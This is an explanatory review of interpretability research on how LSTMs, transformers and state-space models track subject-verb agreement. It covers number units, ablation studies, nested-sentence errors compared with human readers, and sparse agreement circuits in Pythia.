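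The intact LSTM scored at least 98.7% when only adverbs or nothing came between subject and verb. Attractors lowered its accuracy, but distance alone does not explain the drop. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, it scored 92.0% when the verb came straight after the attractor and 99.2% when an adverb separated them, even though the adverb puts the verb further from its subject. Its lowest score, 68.9%, was on sentences such as "the boys near Pat greet the guy". Names may interfere more because they are often subjects in Wikipedia text.

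### Two units out of 1,300

If the network stores grammatical number in only one or two units, setting one of them to zero should sharply reduce accuracy on the sentences that depend on it. The effect should be small if the information is spread over many units. The table gives percentage accuracy, with a dash where the drop was less than 10%.

| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
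|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural subject, singular noun, adverb | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun, adverb | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Plural subject, name | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Plural subject, plural noun | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Plural subject, joined adverbs | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| Singular subject, joined adverbs | 98.7 | – | 82 |
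| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Silencing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and silencing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call these two second-layer units the plural unit and the singular unit. Silencing any other single unit did not consistently bring accuracy down to around chance on the attractor sentences.

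These effects are too large to be chance results, which a search through 1,300 units can easily produce. With 600 sentences, chance variation in a score is about two percentage points, and the largest drop is 44 points. The same two units also stand out across several templates.

The natural sentences would have revealed only one of them. Removing the singular unit had little effect on overall accuracy on those sentences, because they mix many constructions and most are easy. The researchers take this as an argument for using constructed sentences.

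### Holding a number until the verb

To carry the subject's number, a unit has to replace its cell's previous value with that number at the subject, keep it through the intervening words, and output it just before the verb. Plots of the two units, averaged over all the sentences of each type, show their gates doing this. Each unit's input gate opens at a subject of the number it tracks, singular or plural, and then closes. Its forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb.

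The rule for the cell value, C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t C̃_t, shows why both gates matter. Suppose that the subject of "the boy near the cars greets the guy" has left a value of −0.9 in the singular unit, and that each of the next three words supplies an opposing candidate of 0.9. With the forget gate at 0.98 and the input gate at 0.02, the cell value becomes

after "near": 0.98 × (−0.9) + 0.02 × 0.9 = −0.864

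after "the": 0.98 × (−0.864) + 0.02 × 0.9 = −0.829

after "cars": 0.98 × (−0.829) + 0.02 × 0.9 = −0.794

Most of the stored value survives. But if both gates stand at 0.5 when "cars" arrives, the last line changes to

0.5 × (−0.829) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.036

and the record of the singular subject is gone. The gates have to hold at every word, because one lapse is enough to lose the number.

In the real network, the singular unit's cell value is below −1 by the time the verb is due. Candidate values never go below −1, so a unit that has just cleared its cell must write more than once to get there. This fits the plots, where the researchers noticed that the input gate is only partly closed at the word after the subject. They speculate that the delay in closing the gate helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", where the second noun carries the number.

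The output layer turns the stored value into a preference for one verb form. Both units store their number as a negative value, and the singular unit has negative weights to singular verb forms, so the product is positive. For example, if its hidden value is −0.7, a weight of −1 to "greets" adds 0.7 to that word's score, and a weight of +1 to "greet" subtracts 0.7 from that word's score. The gap of 1.4 makes "greets" about four times as probable as "greet", all else being equal. In the real network, each number unit's weights to the singular and plural forms of the test verbs fall into two separate groups, unlike the weights of two arbitrary units plotted for comparison.

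### Ten units for short distances

Silencing either number unit did little harm to agreement in sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so the network must also store number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the cell values of every unit except 776 and 988, taken just after the subject. They then tested it at every later word, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done, using only sentences with attractors. They measured how often the classifier ranked a plural subject above a singular one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

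The classifier did well up to the word before the attractor. At the attractor its score fell to zero, because the other units had switched to the number of the new noun. Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 did well throughout.

The researchers identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer by their output weights, which separate singular from plural verb forms as the long-range units' weights do. A classifier could decode the subject's number from each unit at the subject, and each unit switched at the attractor.

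Ablating units one at a time had missed all ten because they duplicate one another. Suppose each unit adds 0.3 to the score of the right verb form, for a total of 3.0. Removing one still leaves 2.7, which is enough to favour the right form, but removing all ten leaves nothing. When the researchers ablated the ten together, accuracy on the easier sentences fell significantly compared with ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size (p < 0.01). They do not report how far it fell.

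The researchers also found that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units had interfered. This appears to conflict with the finding by Giulianelli and colleagues that, before an error, the same LSTM seemed to store the number wrongly from the start. Both observations could be correct, because Giulianelli and colleagues used classifiers that read whole layers and most of their sentences were more complex, but neither group tested the other's explanation.

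Without unit 776, accuracy is 48.0% for plural subjects with singular attractors and 78.3% when both nouns are plural. If the short-range units alone determined the verb's number whenever a long-range unit was inactive, the verb would agree with the last noun, and these figures would be near zero and near 100%. Something else must therefore also influence the choice of verb.

### A default for the singular

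Part of the answer lies in constants that the network learned during training. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied the same LSTM on the same sentences with a method that divides every hidden and cell value into two parts. One part, β, stems from a chosen word, and the other, γ, from everything else. The output layer adds up its inputs, so the score of each verb form divides in the same way:

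score = Dβ + Dγ + b

where D holds the output weights and b the output layer's own constants. Dropping Dγ shows which verb form the network would choose if only the chosen word counted. The researchers could also keep just the contribution of the constants inside the LSTM's gates and candidates. The table gives the percentage of right choices in the "boy near the car" sentences.

| Subject and second noun | Full LSTM | Subject's part only | Constants' part only |
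|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

Using the constants alone, the LSTM chose a singular verb almost every time. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the LSTM defaults to the singular and predicts a plural verb only when a word in the sentence provides evidence for one.

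The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact figures. Several inputs pass through each gate together, and there is more than one way to divide the credit among them. When the researchers left out every interaction with the constants, accuracy for singular subjects with plural attractors was 60.5% under one way of dividing the credit and 14.3% under another. Both are well below the full LSTM's 87.2%.

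The constants in the output layer work in the opposite direction, favouring plural verbs. This is because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular forms, since English uses the same form for the infinitive and for most persons. Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that this difference in frequency was why the LSTM was less accurate on singular subjects with plural attractors than on the reverse. Because the two biases oppose each other, it is less surprising that removing a number unit left accuracy near 50%.

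If the network defaults to the singular, it is unclear why it needs unit 988 to store singular number. The constants may act through this unit, so that it stores a singular value at any subject unless a plural noun prevents it. Applying the decomposition to unit 988 alone would test this.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) later found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-70m, a small transformer. Most of the internal features that encoded the subject's number were strong for plurals and weak for singulars, and they mainly suppressed a feature that selects singular verbs by default.

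### The same pattern in twenty Italian networks

A footnote in the 2019 paper reports, without figures, that the key findings also held for networks with other random starting weights and training settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) gave figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They tested an Italian LSTM by Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more on the same text, changing only the starting weights.

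In each network, they ranked all 1,300 units by how much silencing each one alone harmed performance. They then silenced the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects with singular attractors, average accuracy fell to chance after two units, and every network reached chance before the fourth unit was silenced. Silencing more units lowered the average to about 10%, which means the networks chose the singular in about 90% of these sentences.

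A singular default predicts this result, which is much clearer than the 48.0% in English. Italian plural verbs do not share their form with the infinitive, so the output layer is less likely to favour them.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English units. Seven of these networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with opposite signs. The English network needed two units because each stores only one grammatical number.

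The researchers repeated the experiment with grammatical gender, using sentences such as "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), in which the adjective has to be masculine. Removing three units reduced accuracy on sentences with an attractor to near chance. The networks showed no default gender, since accuracy did not fall below chance for either gender.

These experiments show that agreement across an attractor depends on very few units. They don't show that those units are enough to determine the verb. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured the two properties separately in transformers. They began with the gap G between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, averaged over many sentences, and defined

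necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

G_ablated is the gap when the chosen units are fixed at their average values. Each sentence has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "the keys to the cabinet" for "the key to the cabinet". G_partner is the gap for the partners. G_swapped is the gap for the original sentences when the chosen units take their values from the partners. Suppose G is 3 and G_partner is −3. If G_ablated is 0.6, the units are 80% necessary. If G_swapped is −1.5, they are 75% sufficient.

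For the English LSTM, the swap would mean running the network on "the boys near the car" with units 776 and 988 set to the values they have in "the boy near the car". If the network then gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", those two units would be enough to set the number of the verb, despite the contributions of the other 1,298.

### Looking for what controls the gates

The number units' gates have to close after the subject and open again after the verb, whatever comes in between. Lakretz and colleagues therefore reasoned that other units must encode something about the sentence's structure. They looked for units that carry information about syntactic depth, the number of phrases still incomplete at a given word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 1 at "ten", rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

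Depth tends to increase with position, so a unit that only counted words could predict depth fairly well. To prevent this, the researchers generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, then sampled words evenly across every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. This left 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences.

They then fitted a linear regression that predicts depth from the hidden values of all 1,300 units. It explained 85% of the variance in depth on held-out sentences, and word frequency made almost no difference. Most units had weights close to zero. The researchers call the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the mean (roughly ±0.24) the syntax units.

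The size of a unit's weight is an uncertain guide to what the unit does. If two units carry the same information, the regression may divide the weight between them, so that both fall below the cut-off. A unit that carries no information about depth can also receive a large weight because it cancels out noise in another unit. The researchers acknowledge that correlations between units affect the weights, so they also silenced the syntax units as a group.

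They compared the damage with that from 1,000 random groups of the same size. On the natural sentences, only about 24 random groups did as much harm (p = 0.024). Results for attractor sentences were similar, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.034, except that plural subjects with singular attractors narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.052). The paper gives no accuracies for these tests, so the effects could be reliable but small.

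The same strategy of selecting units by their response and then removing them has had uneven results in transformers. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 67 constructions. For each construction, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Silencing these units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units, but the average drop ranged from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another. The selected units were far more consistent for some constructions than for others, but this consistency did not predict how much removing them lowered accuracy.

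### Unit 1150

One syntax unit in the LSTM, unit 1150, had an activity pattern that was easy to interpret. Its cell value rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped abruptly right after it. This held when adverbs or a prepositional phrase came between the subject and the verb. It also held in sentences with a relative clause, where the unit stayed active past the clause's verb, and in longer sentences with two extra nouns and two extra verbs before the main verb. The researchers found no pattern they could interpret in the other syntax units.

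Downey (2023), in *Interpretability and Analysis*, notes that a search like this can show whether some unit tracks a chosen property, but not what a given unit tracks. For example, the regression selected unit 1150 because it helps to predict depth, but the plots suggest that it has a more specific role, marking that the main subject has appeared and its verb has not.

The researchers then examined the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the number units. Each gate depends on a weighted sum of inputs from many units. To compare the inputs fairly, the researchers multiplied each weight by the highest activity of the unit it comes from. The table shows how many standard deviations the weight from unit 1150 lies from the average weight to that kind of gate.

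| Receiving unit | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

Suppose that the other inputs to both gates of a number unit add up to zero, which would leave each gate at 0.5. If unit 1150 adds 3.9 to the forget gate's sum and subtracts 3.9 from the input gate's, the gates become

forget gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.9)) = 0.98

input gate = 1 / (1 + e^(3.9)) = 0.02

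These values preserved the singular subject in the earlier example. When unit 1150 falls to zero, both gates return to 0.5 and the number unit starts to lose its contents. After the main verb, unit 1150 becomes negative, which pushes the forget gate towards 0 and the input gate towards 1. The number unit then discards the old subject and can store a new one.

The number units also suppress each other. The weights between them are positive, but their activity is negative while they store a number, so each one tends to close both gates of the other. The network is therefore less likely to store singular and plural at the same time.

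The weights show only that unit 1150 could control the gates, and one result counts against it being decisive. The first experiment silenced each unit in turn, including unit 1150. If this unit alone controlled when the number units hold their contents, removing it should have done about as much damage as removing a number unit. Yet accuracy consistently fell to chance only when unit 776 or 988 was removed. Other units may provide the same signal, as with the ten short-range units. A direct test would be to silence unit 1150 only at the attractor, then check whether the number units' input gates open.

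In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) traced how the subject affects the verb along paths through particular gates and units, rather than studying only single weights. They argue that this gives a finer and more complete account than ablation or diagnostic classifiers.

In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) studied French without using the regression. They trained eight LSTMs and removed each unit in turn while testing whether adjectives and participles agreed in gender with a noun up to 11 words away, including across relative clauses. Each network had between one and five critical units, and removing one lowered accuracy by more than 40% in some constructions with an attractor. Accuracy fell much more for feminine nouns than for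 masculine ones, which suggests a masculine default, unlike in the Italian networks.

In one French network, silencing unit 958 harmed agreement specifically across attractors and longer distances, and Sukumaran and colleagues describe it as a syntax unit. They found it through its effect on behaviour, which is better evidence for such units than a regression weight. But they list no syntax unit for six of the eight networks. Those networks can't be relying on one indispensable unit to control the timing, although several units might control it together.

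### Structure or shortcut

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial heuristics cannot entirely explain the LSTM's success at agreement, and that it has "to some extent" learned to use syntactic structure. The subject is the first noun in all seven templates, so the main rival explanation is still that the LSTM just carries the first noun's number forward. Units 776 and 988 would behave the same way, and removing them would do the same damage, whether the network was tracking the subject or just the first noun.

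Jumelet and colleagues found that accuracy for plural subjects with singular attractors rose from 92.0% to 100% when they kept only the subject's contribution. They take this as a sign that the LSTM tracks syntactic structure, but the subject is also the first noun in these sentences, so keeping only the first noun's contribution would have given the same result.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) also argues that LSTMs truly match verbs with their subjects. It measures how much each input word contributes to the network's prediction. This can distinguish a network that follows the subject from one that follows the nearest noun. Ruling out a network that follows the first noun requires sentences where that noun is not the subject, such as "near the cars the boy greets the guy".

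The evidence that the LSTM tracks structure therefore comes mostly from unit 1150. In the plots for relative clauses, this unit stayed on when the first verb belonged to the clause, so it doesn't simply switch on at the first noun and off at the first verb, although that rule could explain its activity in the seven templates. The unit could instead depend on a count of the verbs still to come, where each "that" adds one, each verb subtracts one, and the unit switches off at zero. This is a realistic possibility because Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs learn to count easily.

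Such a counter would not identify phrases or their head nouns. But it would find the main verb correctly in many nested sentences, which no rule based on the nearest noun or the first verb can do. The phrase "to some extent" seems a fair description of a network that works this way.

The 2019 study provides only the plots, which don't establish whether the timing signal helps the LSTM choose the right verb after a relative clause. The researchers left relative clauses out of their agreement tests because the verb inside the clause also has to agree with a subject, which gives the network a second number to track.

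## Nested sentences and later networks: testing the number-unit account

If an LSTM carries the number of a distant subject in only a few units, it should have trouble when it has to track two subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared. Lakretz and colleagues drew this prediction from the English ablations and tested it on Italian LSTMs. They then gave the same kinds of sentence to Italian speakers to see whether people make errors in the same places.

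### Two subjects and one long-range memory

Consider these two sentences:

the keys that the man holds are red

the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red

Each sentence has an outer subject and verb ("keys" and "are") with an inner subject and verb ("man" and "holds") nested between them. The inner verb directly follows its subject in the first sentence, but an attractor separates the two in the second.

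The long-range units store plural at "keys", and their gates hold that value until "are", so these units are unavailable when "man" arrives. The English LSTM has a separate unit for singular subjects, but the signal that closes the gates after the first subject seems to reach both units, so the singular unit should stay closed too.

The short-range units switch to the number of each new noun. In the first sentence, they still store singular when the network reaches the inner verb, so it may correctly choose "holds" even though the long-range units push it towards "hold". Lakretz and colleagues made no firm prediction for this case. In the second sentence, "cabinets" has switched the short-range units to plural, and no unit in the account still stores the number of "man". The network should then get the inner verb wrong more often than if it guessed. It should get the outer verb right in both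 sentences, although that verb is further from its subject.

For each combination of singular and plural nouns in the second sentence, the table shows whether each group of units would favour the right form of the inner verb.

| Noun that differs in number from the other two | Long-range units | Short-range units |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right |
| Attractor ("cabinets") | Right, by luck | Wrong |
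| Outer subject ("keys") | Wrong | Right |
| Inner subject ("man") | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the last row clearly implies accuracy below chance. In the two middle rows, the outcome depends on which group influences the verb more.

### The Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues chose Italian partly because the Italian LSTM released by Gulordava and colleagues handles nested sentences better than the English one. Silencing unit 815, the Italian LSTM's most important number unit, lowered accuracy from 94 to 75% for plural subjects with singular attractors, and from 98 to 95% for singular subjects with plural attractors. Silencing one unit never reduced an Italian network's accuracy to chance, so these networks spread number over slightly more units than the English one. But the extra units do not provide a second memory, because in nested sentences the second most important unit also carried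 the outer subject's number, less reliably, and the third did not carry number over a long distance.

The researchers generated 4,096 sentences for each of four constructions. In the successive constructions, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the long-range units can finish with one subject before they store the next. The table gives the results for the embedded verb (the verb in the clause after "that") when the two subjects differ in number.

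| Construction | Example, translated | Accuracy on the embedded verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Nearly perfect |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Nearly perfect |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | Above chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Below chance |

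The network was also above chance on the outer verbs of both nested constructions, though it made more errors there than on successive sentences. As predicted, it failed when two long dependencies were open at once, but not when the same two came one after the other.

Plots of unit 815 fit the explanation. In nested sentences, its hidden value kept the number of the outer subject up to the outer verb, even past an inner subject and verb with the opposite number. In successive sentences, the value returned to about zero after the first verb and then took on the number of the second subject. The unit therefore does not hold the first noun's number for the whole sentence, which rules out the simplest version of the first-noun shortcut. A count of outstanding verbs could still control the unit.

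The plots do not show that the outer subject's number causes the errors on the inner verb, and the ablations used only sentences with a single dependency. One could test whether it does by setting unit 815's hidden value to zero for one step, just before the inner verb, while leaving its cell value unchanged. If the account is right, accuracy on the inner verb should rise and accuracy on the outer verb should barely change. Correcting a specific error in this way would be stronger evidence for the account than another ablation that lowers accuracy.

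The limit may also depend on the training text. Lakretz and colleagues cite related experiments with artificial languages, in which LSTMs learned from sentences with up to five levels of nesting but failed on deeper ones. They conclude that these networks' capacity reflects their training data. Sentences with two long nested dependencies are rare in ordinary text, so a second memory would have helped the Italian networks little during training.

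### Italian speakers on the same sentences

The participants were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native speakers of Italian. Each read 540 sentences over two sessions, at one word every half second. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, a third were acceptable, and the rest were fillers, most of them with other kinds of mistake. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed a violation and judged the sentence again at the end. For this comparison, an error meant missing a verb with the wrong number. The main analysis used cases in which the interfering noun was plural, because people make more errors with those.

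People and networks showed several of the same error patterns. Both made few errors on successive sentences, although people made more than the network, probably because their attention lapsed. In nested sentences, both made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, and this difference had a larger effect on the inner verb than on the outer one (in people, p = 0.02 with a short inner dependency and p = 0.008 with a long one). Lakretz and colleagues had predicted this larger effect on the inner verb from the number units, but it is surprising if distance makes agreement hard, because the outer subject is always further from its verb.

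The other prediction for people failed. Lengthening the inner dependency should have made the effect of mismatched subjects much larger, as it did in the network. People made more errors on the longer sentences, but the effect of mismatched subjects did not increase significantly. They also stayed above chance on the inner verb, while the network fell below chance.

That last difference is the main evidence that people process nesting in a way the network does not, but it is weaker than it seems. People were only just above chance (p = 0.028), and chance is hard to define for this task. A participant who noticed nothing would miss every violation by always answering "correct", or none by always answering "incorrect". This kind of bias doesn't affect the network, because it only has to rank two verb forms.

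The participants also practised on 40 training sentences at the start of each session and received feedback after every answer, whereas the network received neither practice nor feedback. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports Lampinen's finding that, even after training, people seem to perform near chance the first few times they meet difficult structures. If so, some of the human advantage on nested sentences may come from learning during the experiment.

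Lakretz and colleagues consider whether the network and people differ only in degree. On this account, the network can track one long dependency at a time and people can track two, but people would fail at three. This fits the fact that sentences with three levels of nesting are nearly impossible to understand. The experiment could not test the idea because it stopped at two levels.

Similar errors can also come from different processes. The network makes its error before the verb, when it predicts the wrong form. In one leading theory of human comprehension, the error comes after the verb, when an unexpected form makes a person search memory for a subject that would match it, and the search sometimes finds the wrong noun. Both processes would make inner verbs harder, so the shared pattern cannot show that people store number in a few specialised cells.

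### GPT-2 fails in the same place

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, and the English Gulordava LSTM on English versions of the nested sentences.

On long nested sentences, the LSTM fell below chance on the inner verb when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns, and when a plural one stood between two singular nouns. These are exactly the cases in the last row of the table above, where the long-range and short-range units both hold the wrong number. A simpler rule that picks the more common number among the three nouns would fail on the same inner verbs, but it would also fail on the outer verb whenever the outer subject differed in number from the other two nouns. The LSTM was above chance on outer verbs.

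The number-unit account fits the short nested sentences less well. Under this account, the outer dependency should be the protected one, as it was in Italian. But the English LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with an error rate above 20% on the outer verb. Greater difficulty with inner verbs, the clearest parallel with people, is therefore not a general property of LSTMs.

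GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. When three words, such as "near the cabinet", separated the two, all four sizes of the model scored below chance if the inner subject was singular and stood between two plural nouns. They stayed above chance on the outer verb.

GPT-2's failure on the same sentences makes the LSTM's failure harder to interpret. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every earlier word and can attend to any of them, so the outer subject does not occupy a memory that the inner subject needs. Because GPT-2 fails without this limit, the LSTM's failure alone is not evidence that its number unit was occupied. That explanation has to rest on the ablations, plots and errors together. GPT-2 may fail for a related reason, such as an attention head that finds the wrong noun, but Lakretz and colleagues tested only its predictions,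 not its internal workings.

All the English models made more errors on verbs with singular subjects, while the Italian LSTMs made more on verbs with plural subjects. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this depends on which verb form carries extra marking, which is the singular in English ("holds") and the plural in Italian.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

The number units handle one kind of agreement. In the Italian LSTM, the most important unit for gender was unit 1100, not unit 815, so the network stored two properties of the same noun in different places. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied seven transformers to test whether larger models reuse units across kinds of agreement.

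The researchers selected 1% of units for each construction, which is 768 units in GPT2-XL (48 layers of 1,600 units). They compared the sets for three kinds of agreement: subject and verb, determiner and noun ("these books"), and a pronoun such as "themselves" with the noun it refers to. Two random sets of this size would share about eight units.

| Constructions compared | Average overlap of selected units |
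|---|---|
| Both determiner-noun agreement | 68.91% |
| Both subject-verb agreement | 40.29% |
| Both pronoun agreement | 23.10% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15.26 to 23.17% |
| Agreement and another kind of grammar | 5.72 to 8.23% |

Different kinds of agreement share two or three times as many units with each other as with the rest of grammar. Most other grammatical categories showed little of this extra overlap among their own constructions. No unit was selected for all 67 constructions, which counts against a general-purpose syntax unit.

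As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences so that the meaning became odd but the grammar stayed correct. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Because this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, they conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it is only slightly lower than the smallest of those overlaps, and well above the overlap with other kinds of grammar. This makes the result harder to interpret, since some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected noun or verb.

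The selected units also may not do what units 776 and 988 do. A number unit has to hold its value before the verb appears, when no agreement error has yet occurred. The researchers selected their units by comparing activity at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which favours units that react to errors. They silenced the units selected for each construction and tested that same construction, but did not report whether silencing the units for one kind of agreement damages another. The evidence that agreement types share a mechanism is therefore mostly correlational, as they acknowledge.

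The overlap also extends across languages to some degree. In the multilingual model Gemma, agreement constructions in English and Russian shared 9.99% of their selected units on average, and those in English and Chinese shared 2.22%. Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

### An agreement circuit that becomes sparser

Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia, a family of transformers whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They studied Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and ten training runs of a smaller model.

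At first, the models always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b chose the correct verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". Its behaviour changed little after that, and it scored 94.8% at the end of training, but the attention heads responsible changed. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had taken over.

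The researchers also counted how many neurons they needed at the subject's position to form a circuit that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient, by the measures described in the previous section. A neuron here is a unit in the part of each layer that processes every position separately. The number tended to fall during training, but unevenly. In Pythia-1b, it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two runs of the smaller model, it jumped after performance suddenly dropped.

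In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, along nearly a single direction. Eight neurons there affect the choice of verb form, and some of them make the correct form less likely.

Fixing this circuit at its average values reduced the gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary. Giving it the values from the partner sentence changed the gap to −2.29, so the circuit is 83% sufficient. The model then gave a higher probability to the verb that agreed with the partner's subject. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia and when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb (76 to 86% necessary and 80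 to 89% sufficient), but it failed on templates with an added adverb.

The researchers built the circuit behind these figures partly by hand and do not claim that it is complete. It leaves out the first layer's neurons, which the model needs for almost everything, and a weaker attention head that also carries number. Still, the swap shows that a few components can determine the verb as well as disrupt it, which is evidence that the LSTM study lacked.

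Like the LSTM, Pythia carries number through very few components and treats the singular as a default. Its plural neurons are nearly as inactive after a singular noun as after a word that is not a noun. But having few neurons for number does not limit a transformer the way having few units limits an LSTM. Pythia applies the same ten neurons separately at every word, so they can register "keys" as plural and "man" as singular without overwriting either. The head must then read from the correct noun. The argument that sparse units lead to failure on nested sentences therefore depends on recurrence and does not apply to Pythia.

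### Gates in selective state-space models

The argument might carry over to newer recurrent networks. A selective state-space model, such as Mamba, has to fit everything it keeps from earlier words into states of fixed size. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the update for each layer, which we can write as

h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

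Here x_t is the layer's representation of the current token, h_t is the layer's state and y_t is its output. A is learned and stays fixed after training. At each token, the layer computes B_t, C_t and the selection gate Δ_t from x_t. B_t controls what the layer writes to its state, and C_t controls what it reads from that state.

Δ_t acts as a single gate that controls both how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new input is written, as in a GRU. For example, suppose that for one coordinate A is −1, B_t is 1, the old state is 0.8 and the new token has x_t = −1. If Δ_t is 0.02, the new state is 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02, or about 0.76, so most of the old value is kept. If Δ_t is 2, the new state is 0.14 × 0.8 − 2, or about −1.89, and little of the old value remains.

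*Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) compares this selection to the gating in an LSTM. However, an LSTM's gates depend partly on its previous hidden state, so unit 1150 can act directly on the gates of the number units in the same layer. A Mamba layer computes its gates only from its current input, x_t, so any signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared would have to come from a lower layer.

Researchers can intervene on such a model by removing a whole layer, or one of the heads into which a layer divides its state. They can also overwrite individual coordinates of the state, or change Δ_t at chosen tokens to make the layer ignore a word or store it more strongly. Silencing coordinates one at a time is much less practical than it was with the LSTM's 1,300 units. The larger model that Yarden and colleagues studied has 56 layers with 128 heads each, and every head's state is a table of 64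 by 128 numbers, for a total of about 59 million values.

The ablation evidence for these models concerns retrieval, the ability to find and reproduce something from earlier in the text. There seems to be no comparable experiment on agreement or other syntax in Mamba, RWKV (another recent recurrent design) or xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM). *Revenge of the Fallen?* measured how well the predictions of Mamba and RWKV match human reading and comprehension data, but it did not test whether the models get agreement right.

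### Retrieval in a few heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) investigated why state-space models do worse than transformers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model has to answer with a letter, so it must identify the right answer and retrieve the letter beside it.

The researchers removed layers one at a time from the end of three models: the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and the state-space models Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Scores on knowledge tests that don't require a letter as the answer fell gradually, but MMLU scores stayed level, then dropped sharply when they removed one particular layer. In the smallest version that still did well on MMLU, removing either of the last two layers caused a large drop.

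Bick and colleagues explain this with two kinds of head. A gather head condenses each answer option into the vector at the end of its line. An aggregate head then combines those vectors and passes on the information needed to choose a letter. They tested the explanation by removing single heads from a shortened Llama whose last two layers had only one head each.

| Heads left in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
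|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.32% | 39.09% |
| Aggregate only | 24.36% | 39.18% |
| Gather only | 25.59% | 39.21% |
| Neither | 25.56% | 39.21% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the model needed each head to choose the letter but not to do the knowledge tests. But the researchers had already removed every other head in those two layers, including any that could have taken over. Removing one of these heads from the full model might do much less harm, as silencing one of the LSTM's ten short-range units did.

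These head ablations were done on the transformer. Bick and colleagues report that state-space models also concentrate retrieval in a few heads among thousands, but those heads shift less sharply from one token to another, so the models need more of them. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence than Llamba that the two designs share a mechanism, because Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama, and it could have acquired the division of labour between gather and aggregate heads that way. Replacing a single gather or aggregate head in a trained state-space model with an attention-based one improved its MMLU score more than putting attention anywhere else, which supports the claim that the weakness lies in these heads.

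### Gates that respond too late

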